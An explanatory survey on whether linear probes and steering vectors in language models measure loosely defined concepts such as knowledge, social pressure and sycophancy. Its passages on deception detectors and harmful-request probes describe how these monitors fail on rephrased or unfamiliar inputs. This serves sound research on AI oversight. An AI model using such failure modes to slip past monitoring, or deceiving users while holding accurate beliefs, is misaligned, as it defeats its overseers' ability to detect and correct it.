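# Validity of linear probes and vector arithmetic for loosely defined concepts in language models

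## What linear probes and difference vectors measure

A linear probe is a small classifier trained on a neural network's internal numbers to test whether they contain information about some property of the input, such as a word's part of speech or a sentence's truth. The method dates from the mid-2010s. Researchers first tried it on word vectors, translation systems and image-recognition networks, as Belinkov recounts in *Probing Classifiers*, mostly with properties that linguists or dataset makers had already defined. Work on language models has since extended it to more loosely defined properties, such as honesty, wellbeing, deception, knowledge and social pressure. Researchers often pair the probe with a second method, which subtracts the model's average internal state on one set of prompts from its average on another.

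Linear probes and difference vectors both give a direction in the space of the model's internal states. Researchers tend to name this direction after the concept they had in mind when they labelled the prompts, but it may not match that concept.

### From text to a score

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries a long list of numbers for each token through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update and adds it to the list. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, write a single step as x′ = x + o, where x is the list before the step and o is the output of one component of the layer. The list is therefore a running sum of the layers' updates, and is usually called the residual stream. An activation here means the value of that list at one layer and one token, a vector h with hundreds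 or thousands of entries. After the last layer, the model converts the final activation into logits, one unnormalised score per possible next token, and then converts the logits into probabilities.

To fit a probe, a researcher collects prompts, labels each one 1 or 0, runs the model on them without changing it, and saves the activation at a chosen layer and token. The probe then computes

s = w·h + b

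which means: multiply each entry of h by a weight, add up the products, and add a constant b. Logistic regression, the commonest way to choose w and b, turns s into a probability and adjusts the weights until the probabilities agree with the labels as well as they can. The researcher then scores prompts that the probe never saw in training. This step matters because a vector with thousands of weights can fit almost any labelling of a few hundred prompts. Choosing the layer is a kind of fitting too. *Don't Ask* (2026), which builds probes for concepts such as "wellbeing" and "interest", picks the layer that best separates its evaluation texts, and admits that the separation there looks better than it should.

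A difference-of-means vector v = μ₊ − μ₋ is the mean activation of the positive prompts minus the mean activation of the negative prompts. It needs no training. The score of a new activation h is v·h.

Researchers usually summarise either kind of score by its AUROC, the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The constant b doesn't affect the AUROC because it shifts every score equally.

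### Six points worked through

Suppose activations had only two entries, and six prompts gave the points below.

| Point | Label | h | Score with v = (2, 1) | Score with w = (2, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | positive | (4, 2) | 10 | 6 |
| B | positive | (3, 3) | 9 | 3 |
| C | positive | (2, 1) | 5 | 3 |
| D | negative | (1, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| E | negative | (0, 1) | 1 | −1 |
| F | negative | (2, 2) | 6 | 2 |

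The positive points average (3, 2) and the negative points average (1, 1), so the difference-of-means vector is (2, 1). Three positives and three negatives make nine positive-negative pairs. The positive point scores higher along this vector in every pair except C and F, where C scores 5 and F scores 6. The AUROC is therefore 8/9, or about 0.89.

Logistic regression gives a different answer on the same points. When a straight line can separate the two groups, as it can here, unregularised logistic regression converges to the separator with the widest margin, a fact that Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, use to explain where the method goes astray. The widest margin here belongs to w = (2, −1) with b = −2.5. Every positive now outranks every negative, and the AUROC is 1. (These are the points that produced both vectors. A real analysis would report the figure for held-out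 prompts.)

The second entry has opposite signs in the two directions, so a larger value raises the score under one and lowers it under the other. The labels don't determine which one represents the concept. Marks and Tegmark describe a case where truth lies along one direction and an unrelated feature lies along another that is not at right angles to it. Logistic regression tilts away from the unrelated feature, which improves the classification but makes its estimate of the truth direction less accurate. In their experiments on LLaMA-2 models, difference-of-means probes classified about as well as the alternatives and found directions with more influence on the model's output. However, the difference-of-means vector also includes anything else that differs on average between the two groups of prompts.

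### Comparing, adding and removing directions

Cosine similarity measures how closely the directions of two vectors match, regardless of their lengths: cos(u, v) = u·v / (|u||v|). It runs from −1 (opposite) through 0 (at right angles) to 1 (the same direction). For the two vectors above it is (4 − 1)/5 = 0.6, an angle of 53 degrees. Agreement can be much closer on real data. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, looked for a positive-to-negative sentiment direction in the small model GPT-2. They found a cosine of 0.99 between the logistic-regression and difference-of-means directions, and less than 0.01 between either one and a random direction. This shows that the two methods agree, but they could still agree on a direction that mixes sentiment with something else in the data.

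Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model runs, to see how its output changes. Tigges and colleagues started from a glowing film review and added increasingly negative multiples of their sentiment direction; the continuations became steadily more negative and stayed readable. They were still wary of the technique because it can push activations outside their normal range. Its effects also vary from prompt to prompt. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found steering more reliable where the individual differences behind an averaged vector pointed in similar directions. The averaged vector alone does not show how much those directions vary.

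Ablation removes a direction from an activation h by replacing h with h − (h·u)u, where u is the unit vector along the direction. The model then continues from the new activation. For point F and the vector (2, 1), this subtracts (2.4, 1.2) and leaves (−0.4, 0.8), which has a score of 0. When Tigges and colleagues ablated the sentiment direction on a standard set of film-review sentences, the model lost 76% of its above-chance accuracy at classifying them.

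### Why a concept might be a direction at all

Linear probes and difference vectors rely on the linear representation hypothesis, the conjecture that networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space, where a weighted sum can read them. The hypothesis grew out of the observation that, in word vectors, "king" minus "queen" is close to "man" minus "woman". A fair amount of evidence supports it. The studies that Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) collect in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* include linear readouts of the latitude and longitude of places, the release dates of books, political leaning and the sentiment of film reviews. Some theory supports it too. Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, assume a simplified world in which a set of yes-or-no concepts determines the next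 word, and prove that training by gradient descent to predict that word pushes the difference vectors of any one concept towards being parallel.

The strong version of the linear representation hypothesis, that every feature a network uses is a direction, is false. Lee and colleagues list counterexamples, such as days of the week, which several models arrange in a circle. No counterexample can refute the weak version, that some features are directions, because it doesn't specify which ones. They conclude that the claim only becomes testable once the model, layer, feature and data are specified. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) also separates two claims that the hypothesis conflates: that a model represents features linearly, and that a linear function can read them out.

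In a case covered by Lee and colleagues' survey, Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes on a model that had learned the board game Othello from lists of moves. Probes for "black piece" and "white piece" reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes for "my piece" and "your piece", on the same kind of model, reached 99%. The researchers had only changed how they described the board. They could notice and correct the bad description because the rules of Othello determine what is on every square. No such rules exist for a loose concept like "social pressure", so a poor result might mean that the concept was described wrongly or that the model doesn't represent it, and a good result might reflect a neighbouring concept. The proofs that Lee and colleagues review are little help here because they cover only the last layer, while experimenters usually find their clearest directions in the middle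 layers.

### Four claims of rising strength

A researcher who has fitted a probe for a concept might claim any of the following.

1. **Decodability.** The score predicts the label on held-out prompts.
2. **Tracking.** The score follows the named concept, and not something that happened to go along with it in the data.
3. **Use.** The model's output depends on the direction.
4. **Mechanism.** The direction is one part of a process whose other parts are known: which components write it, which read it, and what they do with it.

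Papers often establish decodability and discuss their results as if they had shown use or mechanism. Each step needs evidence of its own.

The gap between decodability and tracking takes two lines of algebra, which Klein (2026) gives in *Decodability Is Not Validity*. Let T be the target concept and N a nuisance, a different property that may be correlated with it, each either 0 or 1. Compare the scores s₁ = T and s₂ = T + 0.5N. When T is 1, s₂ is 1 or 1.5; when T is 0, it is 0 or 0.5. Both scores rank every positive above every negative, so both have an AUROC of 1, yet only s₂ moves when N changes and T stays put. Real probes do the same. Klein trained probes for the sentiment a restaurant review expresses about the service, on data where sentiment about the food agreed with it 90% of the time. Then he had the probes score edited versions of reviews in which only the opinion of the food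 had changed. For Qwen2.5-7B, among probes with statistically equivalent AUROC, that edit moved the "service" score by between 54% and 83% of the distance between good and bad service. A reader who saw only the AUROCs could not have told these probes apart. (A probe can also succeed by its own learning, which is what control tasks with arbitrary labels are for.)

A probe's score can track a concept that the model does not use, because fitting a probe does not involve checking the model's output. Belinkov describes experiments in which probes could learn to predict a property even though it had the same value in every example of the model's training data and so could not help with the task. He also reports that when Elazar and colleagues removed grammatical properties from a model's activations, high probe accuracy did not necessarily mean a large loss in performance. Lee and colleagues distinguish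 the formation of a representation from its use. Only an intervention such as steering or ablation can test use, but evidence of use does not show that a direction tracks the concept it is named after. Adding Klein's mixed direction T + 0.5N to the activations might well change the output, but that change would not show that the direction should be called T.

Finally, a model can depend on a direction in ways that nobody has traced. Two of the better-understood examples concern templated film reviews and capital cities. Tigges and colleagues identified nine attention heads (the components that move information between tokens) that GPT-2 uses in one film-review task. Some heads collect sentiment from the adjective and verb and store a summary at the word "movie", and others use that summary when the model completes the sentence. Merullo and colleagues isolated a vector in a somewhat larger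 GPT-2 model that turns "Poland" into "Warsaw". When they inserted it into a string of nonsense words ending in "China", "Beijing" became the model's top prediction. Across all countries, the right capital came first only 21.3% of the time, and in about 37% of cases the insertion had no real effect.

### Detectors and measurements

How much of this a researcher has to prove depends on what the probe is for. One common purpose is detection, such as warning a company when a model is about to deceive a user. A detector only has to predict well where it is deployed, so it can respond to another feature instead of deception itself, as long as that feature accompanies deception in every conversation it monitors. Because the two may not occur together in new conditions, *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) puts performance on unfamiliar data ahead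 of performance on data like the training set, citing earlier truth probes that failed on sentences containing "not".

Using a score as a measurement requires more evidence than using it to predict labels. A measurement stands for a quantity in an argument, such as the claim that a model's knowledge stayed constant while the pressure on it rose. That argument fails if the score partly measures something else, even if it predicts the labels well. The score therefore needs construct validity, which is the body of evidence for interpreting it as a measure of the concept it is named after.

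In an experiment at Google DeepMind, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026, *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*) fitted a "factuality" direction in the model Gemma 3 that cleanly separated true from false answers to held-out questions. After they told the model that it was "opposite day" and gave it a couple of examples, true answers scored as false and false ones as true. They refitted the direction with opposite-day prompts in the training data, but it still reversed on questions about consciousness after a long role-play on that subject, while holding roughly steady on general science. Someone using the direction only as a detector can treat this as a failure in new conditions and respond with more varied data or a narrower deployment. Someone using it to measure truth also has to reconsider what the score measured before the reversal, since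 it might have been truth or the answer that fits the role the model is playing.

A loose definition makes the second problem far worse. Someone using a detector can usually replace the vague word with an event that anyone can check, such as whether the model goes on to give the wrong answer. Marks and Tegmark could try to measure "truth" because they narrowed it to the factual accuracy of simple, uncontroversial statements. For "wellbeing" or "social force", the labelling rule is often the only definition available. Any probe that predicts the labels then looks correct, and another reasonable rule could yield a different direction for which the same name would be equally justified.

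Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Human-like Social Compliance in Large Language Models*, claim that a model gives in to a mistaken user or group when a social signal outweighs its own knowledge, and they describe this as one vector overpowering another. If they are right, how readily a model abandons a correct answer depends on the relative strength of two measurable quantities. This explanation is only as informative as the evidence that those quantities are social force and knowledge.

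## Defining the concept before fitting anything

Before fitting a probe for "knowledge" or "social force", a researcher has to choose a rule for labeling examples. Psychologists faced the same difficulty with intelligence and anxiety, which nobody can observe directly either. They call such concepts constructs, and the measurement theory that they and other social scientists developed applies to probes with little change.

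### From a word to a label

*Measurement Validity* (Adcock and Collier, 2001) distinguishes four levels. The background concept is everything people mean by a word. The systematised concept is the one meaning a researcher adopts, usually as an explicit definition. An indicator is a procedure for scoring cases, and the fourth level is the scores it produces. Operationalisation is the step from the systematised concept to the indicator. For knowledge, the systematised concept might be "prefers the correct answer to wrong ones when nobody suggests an answer". The indicator might compare the probabilities the model assigns to a list of candidate answers, and the scores would be the resulting labels.

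Construct validity requires something different at each step, and the first requirement is that researchers state which meaning of the concept they have chosen. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, accept that people can measure a concept with several conflicting meanings, as long as they state which one they are measuring. Otherwise a dispute about meanings looks like a dispute about data. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), who set out the idea of construct validity in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, imagine two users of a test of "aggressiveness". One takes the word to mean open assault on other people, while the other also includes repressed hostility. Evidence that convinces the second user that the test works will therefore convince the first that it doesn't.

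The indicator then has to include the concept's properties and leave out others. Jacobs and Wallach describe American healthcare models that were meant to find the patients with the greatest care needs but predicted care costs, which also depend on access to care. Black patients made up only 18% of the people whom one such model selected for extra help. More accurate cost predictions would not have fixed this, because Black patients had lower past costs than white patients with comparable needs.

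Finally, the scores have to relate to other measurements in the ways the concept implies. Cronbach and Meehl call these expected relations the concept's nomological network. In their hypothetical example, a test meant to measure proneness to anxiety correlates 0.45 with friends' ratings of tenseness, 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, and hardly at all with social class or career aims. The last two results matter as much as the first two because they are evidence against the rival interpretation that the test measures academic ambition. On this view, validity is a matter of degree, and no single correlation establishes it. Schimmack complains in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few psychologists follow Cronbach and Meehl's advice, so nobody knows how valid many popular measures are.

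A probe's score stands in for the labels, which themselves stand in for the concept. Held-out AUROC tests only how well the score predicts the labels. *Correct Codes for the Wrong Reasons* (Pita, 2026) makes a similar point about using language models to label text. It argues that agreement with human annotators shows that the labels are reliable, but not what they measure. In one study it cites, ChatGPT and human raters judged romantic attraction from transcripts of speed dates. Their ratings correlated at 0.21 to 0.35 with each other, but only at about 0.12 with whether the daters exchanged contact details. Both had taken negative wording as a sign of rejection, although it weakly predicted attraction in these transcripts.

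### What "knowledge" might mean

At least five meanings are in use, and each implies its own labelling rule.

1. *Truth.* Label the activation 1 if the statement in the prompt is true.
2. *Correct answer.* Label it 1 if the model answers this prompt correctly.
3. *Unpressured probability.* Label it 1 if the model gives the correct answer a probability above some cut-off when nobody has suggested another answer.
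4. *Ranking.* Score it by how often the model ranks a correct answer above a wrong one.
5. *Consistency and use.* Label it 1 if the model gives the answer however the question is worded, accepts what follows from it, and relies on it in other tasks.

The truth rule is the easiest to apply, but it gives every model the same labels, including models whose training data lacked the fact. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, use the statement that the city of Bissau is in Congo. The statement is false, but a model that never encountered Bissau in training has no basis for accepting or rejecting it. They therefore add a third label, "neither", for such statements, and build examples from invented names ("The city of Staakess is located in Marbate").

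The correct-answer rule depends on the wording of the question as well as on the model. Fierro, Dhar and colleagues point out in *Defining Knowledge* (2024) that a model may complete "The capital of Germany is" with Berlin and a rephrased version with Hamburg. Using probabilities avoids relying on one sampled answer, but it requires a cut-off, and the probability of a correct answer may be split between different forms, such as "NYC" and "New York City".

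Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, propose the ranking rule to deal with these problems. For a question q, they take every pair of a correct answer a and a plausible wrong answer ã, and compute

K = (number of pairs with S(q, a) > S(q, ã)) / (number of pairs)

where S is any function that uses the model to score an answer. K is close to an AUROC calculated within a single question. The full definition also averages K over rewordings of the question, although their experiment used one wording for each.

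The definition is incomplete until someone chooses S, and the choice matters a lot. Gekhman and colleagues asked three models about 1,700 factual questions, such as who wrote a given book. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question and used another language model to grade them. They then computed K twice, first using the probabilities of the answers and then using a linear probe trained to predict correctness from the model's activations. K was higher with the probe, by 40% on average (57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama). For 9% of the questions, the probe scored the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. Those facts count as perfectly known under the ranking rule with a probe but unknown under the correct-answer rule. Gekhman and colleagues call this hidden knowledge, though someone who thinks that knowing a fact includes being able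 to say it could accept all of these results and still reject the name.

The consistency-and-use rule is the strictest. Fierro and colleagues take one version from the philosopher Crispin Sartwell, which requires the model to believe the statement and everything that follows from it, and nothing that contradicts it. They tested Llama-3-8B on "platypuses are mammals". The model answered that platypuses are mammals and have fur, but also that platypuses lay eggs and mammals don't, which together imply that platypuses are not mammals. So the model fails Sartwell's test. It passes a looser test, which requires only that the belief lead to mostly correct predictions on relevant matters. It also passes a third, which requires a true belief with a sound justification, because its step-by-step explanation was correct.

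Experts don't agree on which test to use. Fierro and colleagues surveyed 105 people, mostly philosophers and computer scientists. Sixty percent of the philosophers disagreed with the looser, predictive definition of knowledge, even though it matches how many researchers evaluate models. Fifty-four percent of the philosophers said current language models don't know anything, while the computer scientists were almost evenly split on the question.

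### Four standards for a belief

Most of these rules label questions or answers. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, instead propose four standards for deciding when something inside the model should count as a belief. Each standard can be met to a greater or lesser degree.

Accuracy requires the readout to be mostly right on questions where the model should have true beliefs. Accuracy alone is not enough, because it can only be tested on questions with settled answers, where truth coincides with other properties, such as "true and easy to verify online" or "accepted by the scientific community".

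A readout is coherent if its scores fit the logic and meaning of the sentences. If it gives "Paris is in France" a high score, it should give the negation a low one, and swapping the halves of a sentence joined by "and" should not change the score. A researcher can test coherence without knowing which sentences are true. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent readout won't give high scores to both "even" and "odd". Coherence alone is not enough, since a readout that tracks what most Westerners believe can also be nearly coherent.

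Uniformity requires the same readout to work across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers. Herrmann and Levinstein defend it on practical grounds. A model might track truth differently in each subject, but a researcher who needed a new probe for each one couldn't use probes where the answers are unknown.

Use requires the model to rely on the representation when it produces its output, in the way that beliefs guide action. This is hard to test because a model trying to deceive needs accurate beliefs as much as one trying to inform, yet the two behave very differently.

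The four standards apply to a model at one moment. Herrmann and Levinstein do not say how a belief should change during a conversation, except to suggest that some beliefs should not generally change in response to new information. Any study of social pressure has to specify how beliefs should change, because it compares the model before and after somebody contradicts the model.

### What "social force" might mean

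The term has at least three readings.

- *A property of the prompt.* Label the activation 1 if the prompt contains a social cue: an authority who gives an answer, a group that agrees on one, or a user who insists.
- *A shift in the output.* Score it by how much the cue changes the model's probabilities.
- *Compliance.* Label it 1 if the model answers correctly without the cue and gives the suggested wrong answer with it.

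An experimenter would call the social cue the treatment and the change in the model's answer the outcome. EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Measurement in Experiments*, a methods guide, treats the treatment and outcome as measures of two separate concepts whose relation is being studied. Using one name for both concepts hides that relation. For example, if a researcher labels social force by whether the model complies, the finding that models comply when social force is high is true by definition.

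"Force" also suggests something that pushes against the evidence, and a social cue may be evidence. Social psychologists have distinguished normative from informational influence since Deutsch and Gerard's *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (1955). People under normative influence conform because others expect it and they want to fit in or avoid disapproval, while people under informational influence accept what others say as evidence about the world. In their experiment, people judged the lengths of lines after hearing others give wrong answers. Those who answered anonymously went along with the group less often than those who answered face to face, which points to normative influence. Anonymous participants still made some of the group's errors, which a wish for approval explains less easily.

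Normative influence applies to a model only by analogy, because a model has no social ties to lose. The nearest counterpart is a tendency to agree with users whether or not they are likely to be right. Training could produce this tendency. Herrmann and Levinstein note that fine-tuning on people's ratings makes models better at telling users what they want to hear. Informational influence applies more directly. Most people learn most things from what others say, and the philosopher J. L. Austin, whom Fierro and colleagues discuss, thought trust in authority and testimony essential to communication.

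The two kinds of influence should produce different patterns. If the model treats the user's remark as evidence, "I looked it up in the constitution" should shift its answer more than "I'm only guessing, but please agree with me". If the model tends to agree regardless of evidence, that difference should be small, and an explicit request to agree might have more effect. Repeating a claim five times adds little evidence, so a model that shifts further with every repetition seems more likely to be conforming, although repetition can also signal confidence.

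### One question, several labels

Suppose that a model, asked for the capital of Australia, gives Canberra a probability of 0.55, Sydney 0.40 and all other answers 0.05. A user then says that the capital is Sydney. How far should this move a reasonable listener? That depends on how often users say "Sydney" when it is right and when it is wrong. Say that they do so 80% of the time if the capital is Sydney and 30% of the time if it is somewhere else, Sydney being a common mistake. Bayes' rule multiplies each starting probability by the matching figure:

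- Canberra: 0.55 × 0.3 = 0.165
- Sydney: 0.40 × 0.8 = 0.320
- Other: 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.015

These add up to 0.5, and dividing each by the total gives Canberra 0.33, Sydney 0.64 and other answers 0.03. Weighing the evidence correctly has now led the model to answer "Sydney", the wrong answer that the user suggested.

The researcher saves one activation, at the last token before the model's answer to the user. Here are the labels it could receive.

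| Concept | Rule | What the rule checks | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Truth | The user's statement is false | 0 |
| Knowledge | Correct answer | The model answers "Sydney" | 0 |
| Knowledge | Unpressured probability, cut-off 0.5 | Canberra had 0.55 | 1 |
| Knowledge | Unpressured probability, cut-off 0.8 | Canberra had 0.55 | 0 |
| Knowledge | Ranking, before the user's remark | Canberra beat Sydney, Melbourne and Perth | 1 |
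| Knowledge | Ranking, after the user's remark | Canberra beats only Melbourne and Perth | 0.67 |
| Knowledge | Consistency and use | Suppose one rewording in five had produced "Sydney" | 0 |
| Social force | Property of the prompt | The user asserts an answer | 1 |
| Social force | Shift in the output | The log-odds of Sydney over Canberra rise | 0.98 |
| Social force | Compliance | Right without the remark, wrong with it | 1 |

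The log-odds in the table are the natural logarithm of one answer's probability divided by the other's. If each answer is a single token, they equal the difference between the two logits, so they are easy to compute from a model's output. Here they rise from ln(0.40/0.55) = −0.32 to ln(0.64/0.33) = 0.66.

A more confident model might receive the same remark after starting with probabilities of 0.90 for Canberra, 0.08 for Sydney and 0.02 for other answers. The same calculation then gives 0.79 for Canberra and 0.19 for Sydney. The log-odds again shift by 0.98, because the remark carries the same evidence, but Canberra's probability falls by 0.11 instead of 0.22, and the compliance label is 0 instead of 1. Depending on the measure, social force is therefore equal in the two cases, twice as great in the first, or present only in the first. The compliance label partly measures the model's initial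 confidence, so it is a poor measure of anything that is supposed to compete with knowledge.

Even a confident model should sometimes change its answer. If the speaker is an expert who says "Sydney" 95% of the time when Sydney is the right answer and 5% of the time when it isn't, the confident model should end up giving Sydney a probability of 0.62. A researcher who knows the right answer sees the model abandoning a fact, but given the information the model had, trusting the expert was more likely to be correct.

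### Writing the definition down

All five knowledge rules tend to give the same labels on easy, undisputed questions, so a probe fitted to those questions could have learned any of the five. The researcher can address this before fitting anything.

The first step is to write the definition as a list of conditions and a rule for combining them. Pita recommends this for labelling text, so that when a label is wrong, anyone can see which condition failed. A usable definition of knowledge might be "with no answer suggested, the model gives the correct answer a higher probability than each of ten plausible wrong ones, in at least four of five wordings". This specifies the cut-off, the comparison and the role of wording, so another researcher can reject any of them. A definition of social force should also specify whether evidence counts. Excluding evidence requires prompts that vary the pressure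 while keeping the speaker's apparent reliability fixed.

Second, find the cases where rival definitions disagree. Klein recommends naming the plausible nuisances for any direction that supposedly measures a concept, and rival definitions are a good place to look for them. Third, predict the probe's score on each case, in writing. For a probe that scores a question together with a candidate answer, the predictions could look like this:

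| Case | If the score tracks truth | If it tracks the model's unpressured preference | If it tracks the answer the model is about to give |
|---|---|---|---|
| A correct answer that the model always ranks low | High | Low | Low |
| A popular misconception that the model prefers | Low | High | High |
| A correct answer that the model preferred until a user talked it out of it | High | High | Low |

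Three kinds of test item are enough to separate these readings, because no two columns match. For social force, one useful item is a user who suggests the *right* answer. A direction for the presence of a social cue should score high on this item, while a direction for compliance should score low. Another is an unsigned reference table that lists Sydney as the capital of Australia, which may shift the output as much as a person would, even though nobody is exerting pressure.

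Predictions of "high" and "low" scores need numbers too. A researcher could express each prediction as a share of the gap between the two training groups' average scores, and say beforehand what share would count as failure. Otherwise, almost any pattern can be made to fit after the fact. A single failed prediction doesn't show whether the probe, the labels or the theory is at fault, as Cronbach and Meehl point out for tests that fail to correlate as expected. But repeated failures show that the researcher has defined the concept too loosely to support the claim.

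### Measuring before defining

One reasonable objection is that scientists often measure a concept before they can define it. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of temperature. People started with the observation that some things feel hotter than others. They noticed that a column of mercury expands when things feel hotter, and trusted the thermometer before they had a theory of heat. Eventually it replaced the sense of touch as the standard. Insisting on a finished definition of temperature at the start would have prevented the work that produced one. Intelligence tests followed a similar path. Psychologists first accepted Alfred Binet's scale because it agreed with teachers' judgements, and later trusted the scale over the teachers.

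It is legitimate to explore by fitting a probe with a rough label. But the thermometer gained its authority from evidence other than its agreement with touch. Observers agreed with each other more closely when they used it, samples of the same material melted at nearly the same reading, and the kinetic theory later explained why mercury expands. None of this evidence was used to make the instrument. A probe can gain authority in the same way if its score predicts things that its labels never contained, or reveals a pattern in results that had looked irregular, as changing the labels to "my piece" and "your piece" did in the Othello experiments.

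The researcher then has to state the revised concept and test it on new data, because a revision based on the old data will naturally fit that data. The name has to change with the concept. If someone looks for social force, finds a direction that responds to any confident assertion, and still calls it social force, they have changed what the term refers to rather than refined the concept.

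## Building the contrast set and finding what else separates it

After writing down a definition, the researcher needs two groups of prompts that differ in the defined concept, but the groups will differ in other ways too. Suppose social pressure shifts the activation by a vector d₁, an extra sentence shifts it by d₂, and naming a second city shifts it by d₃. If every positive prompt has all three properties and no negative prompt has any, the difference-of-means vector is d₁ + d₂ + d₃. Neither collecting more data of the same kind nor fitting a probe will separate the three.

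The prompt "What is the capital of Australia? My professor says it's Sydney." is meant to exert pressure. The choice of contrasting prompt determines what else differs between the two.

| Second sentence of the comparison prompt | What still differs |
|---|---|
| None | Length, a person, the word "Sydney", a proposed answer, pressure |
| "My professor lives in Sydney." | A proposed answer, pressure |
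| "An old atlas says it's Sydney." | Whether the source is a person, and how reliable it is |
| "My professor says it's Canberra." | Which city the professor names, and whether the answer is right |

The first comparison is the easiest to write and the least informative. The other comparisons don't isolate pressure either, but a direction that separates the pressured prompt from all of them has fewer alternative explanations.

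Multiple-choice prompts add another difference. If the answer that expresses the concept is usually option A, the vector includes whatever distinguishes A from B. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) attributes some of the variation in steering results to answer letters. On some datasets steering worked better when the intended answer was A, and on others when it was B. Swapping the letters in half of the prompts cancels that part of the difference.

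### What the text alone gives away

The easiest check is to predict the labels without the language model, using a bag-of-words classifier. This classifier uses only the word counts in each prompt and ignores word order. The usual version, TF-IDF with logistic regression, gives less weight to words that occur in most prompts. If the classifier predicts the labels as well as the probe does, the probe's accuracy is no evidence that the language model represents anything beyond vocabulary.

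Text classifiers often do very well. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.90 to 0.98 from word patterns alone on toxic messages and jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training). Sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, is closer to social force. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), a bag-of-words classifier trained on the responses scored 0.84 to 0.97. The activation probes beat it by only 0.01 to 0.03 on Gemma and by 0.03 to 0.08 on Llama.

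The baseline has to be strong. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) tried four text-only classifiers on the same training and test splits as its probe for unsafe requests, and the best one used sequences of three to five characters instead of whole words. Training the baseline on fewer prompts than the probe will understate how well the baseline can perform. The toxicity classifier in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* scored 0.84 with 500 labels and 0.90 with about 5,000.

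*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) turns the comparison into a rule that a probe is evidence of information inside the model only if it beats both the strongest text classifier and always guessing the more common label. The rule is a good minimum, but a model computes its activations from the text, so a probe that beats word counts may only be picking up word order or layout. If a probe fails, these prompts can't distinguish a probe for the concept from a probe for the words that go with it, so the failure doesn't prove that the probe relies on vocabulary.

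Length needs a separate check, which can be done without training by ranking the prompts by character count and computing the AUROC. If the AUROC is far from 0.5 in either direction, the groups need to be matched on length. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, compared benchmark questions with a median of 248 characters to chat requests with a median of 113. To remove the difference, Devbunova divided the benchmark questions into 30 length bins and drew the same number of chat requests from each bin, which left 1,076 prompts of each kind.

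A third check is to fit the probe to the model's input embeddings, the vectors it looks up for each token before its first layer. These vectors don't depend on the surrounding text, so their average over a prompt holds roughly the same information as a word count. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) ran this check on a probe for ten emotions, where chance accuracy is 10%. The bag-of-words classifier reached 54.6%, the embedding probe 54.5%, and the best layer 63.6%. The model's layers added about nine points, and the other 44 points above chance were available before the first layer. The average should cover the whole prompt, because if every prompt ends with the same token, a probe on that token's embedding can do no better than chance and the baseline will be misleadingly low.

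### Splits and matched pairs

Testing on held-out prompts is weak evidence if the training set contains close variants of them. Five rewordings of a question about Canberra will usually all have the label "known", so a probe trained on four of them could learn to label any prompt containing "Canberra" as "known" and get the fifth right. *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets* (Ray Choudhury and Kalra, 2023) found this kind of repetition in most of 17 datasets used to probe for grammar. In the worst, 98% of the test items also appeared in the training data with only one label. On another part-of-speech dataset, removing such items cut a linear probe's accuracy by 16% on the language model BERT and by 59% on an untrained copy of BERT.

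The remedy is to keep all versions of a question, and both halves of any pair, on the same side of the train-test split. A stricter split holds out whole sources. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognise harmful requests. The probes were at least 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the same datasets, but often less than 20% accurate on harmful requests from other datasets. One probe on Gemma-3-27B fell from 99.4% to zero.

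Wang and colleagues used matched pairs to find the cause of the failure. They had GPT-4o replace the harmful part of each request with something harmless and keep the sentence structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still classified 63–92% of these harmless requests as harmful. When GPT-4o reworded the harmless requests, accuracy rose to 83–100%. The probes had mostly learned how people phrase harmful requests. They had also learned some of the vocabulary, since they flagged 40–80% of harmless questions such as how to kill a Python process.

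Pairs like these are useful in training as well as in testing. If every harmful request has a harmless twin with the same structure, structure no longer predicts the label. (Klein's edited restaurant reviews are similar, but they measure a probe that already exists.)

### When the label and the source coincide

Examples can't be matched across classes when each class comes from its own dataset. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) used 250 problems from each of three benchmarks: LogiQA for deduction, ARC-Challenge for induction, and αNLI for abduction, or finding the best explanation. A linear probe on Qwen3-14B distinguished the three types of reasoning with 100% accuracy. A probe for the name of the benchmark was necessarily just as accurate, because both sets of labels divide the problems in the same way. The benchmarks also differ in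 vocabulary, subject and layout, and αNLI offers two answers while the others offer four. We therefore can't tell from this design whether the probe learned to recognize deduction or LogiQA.

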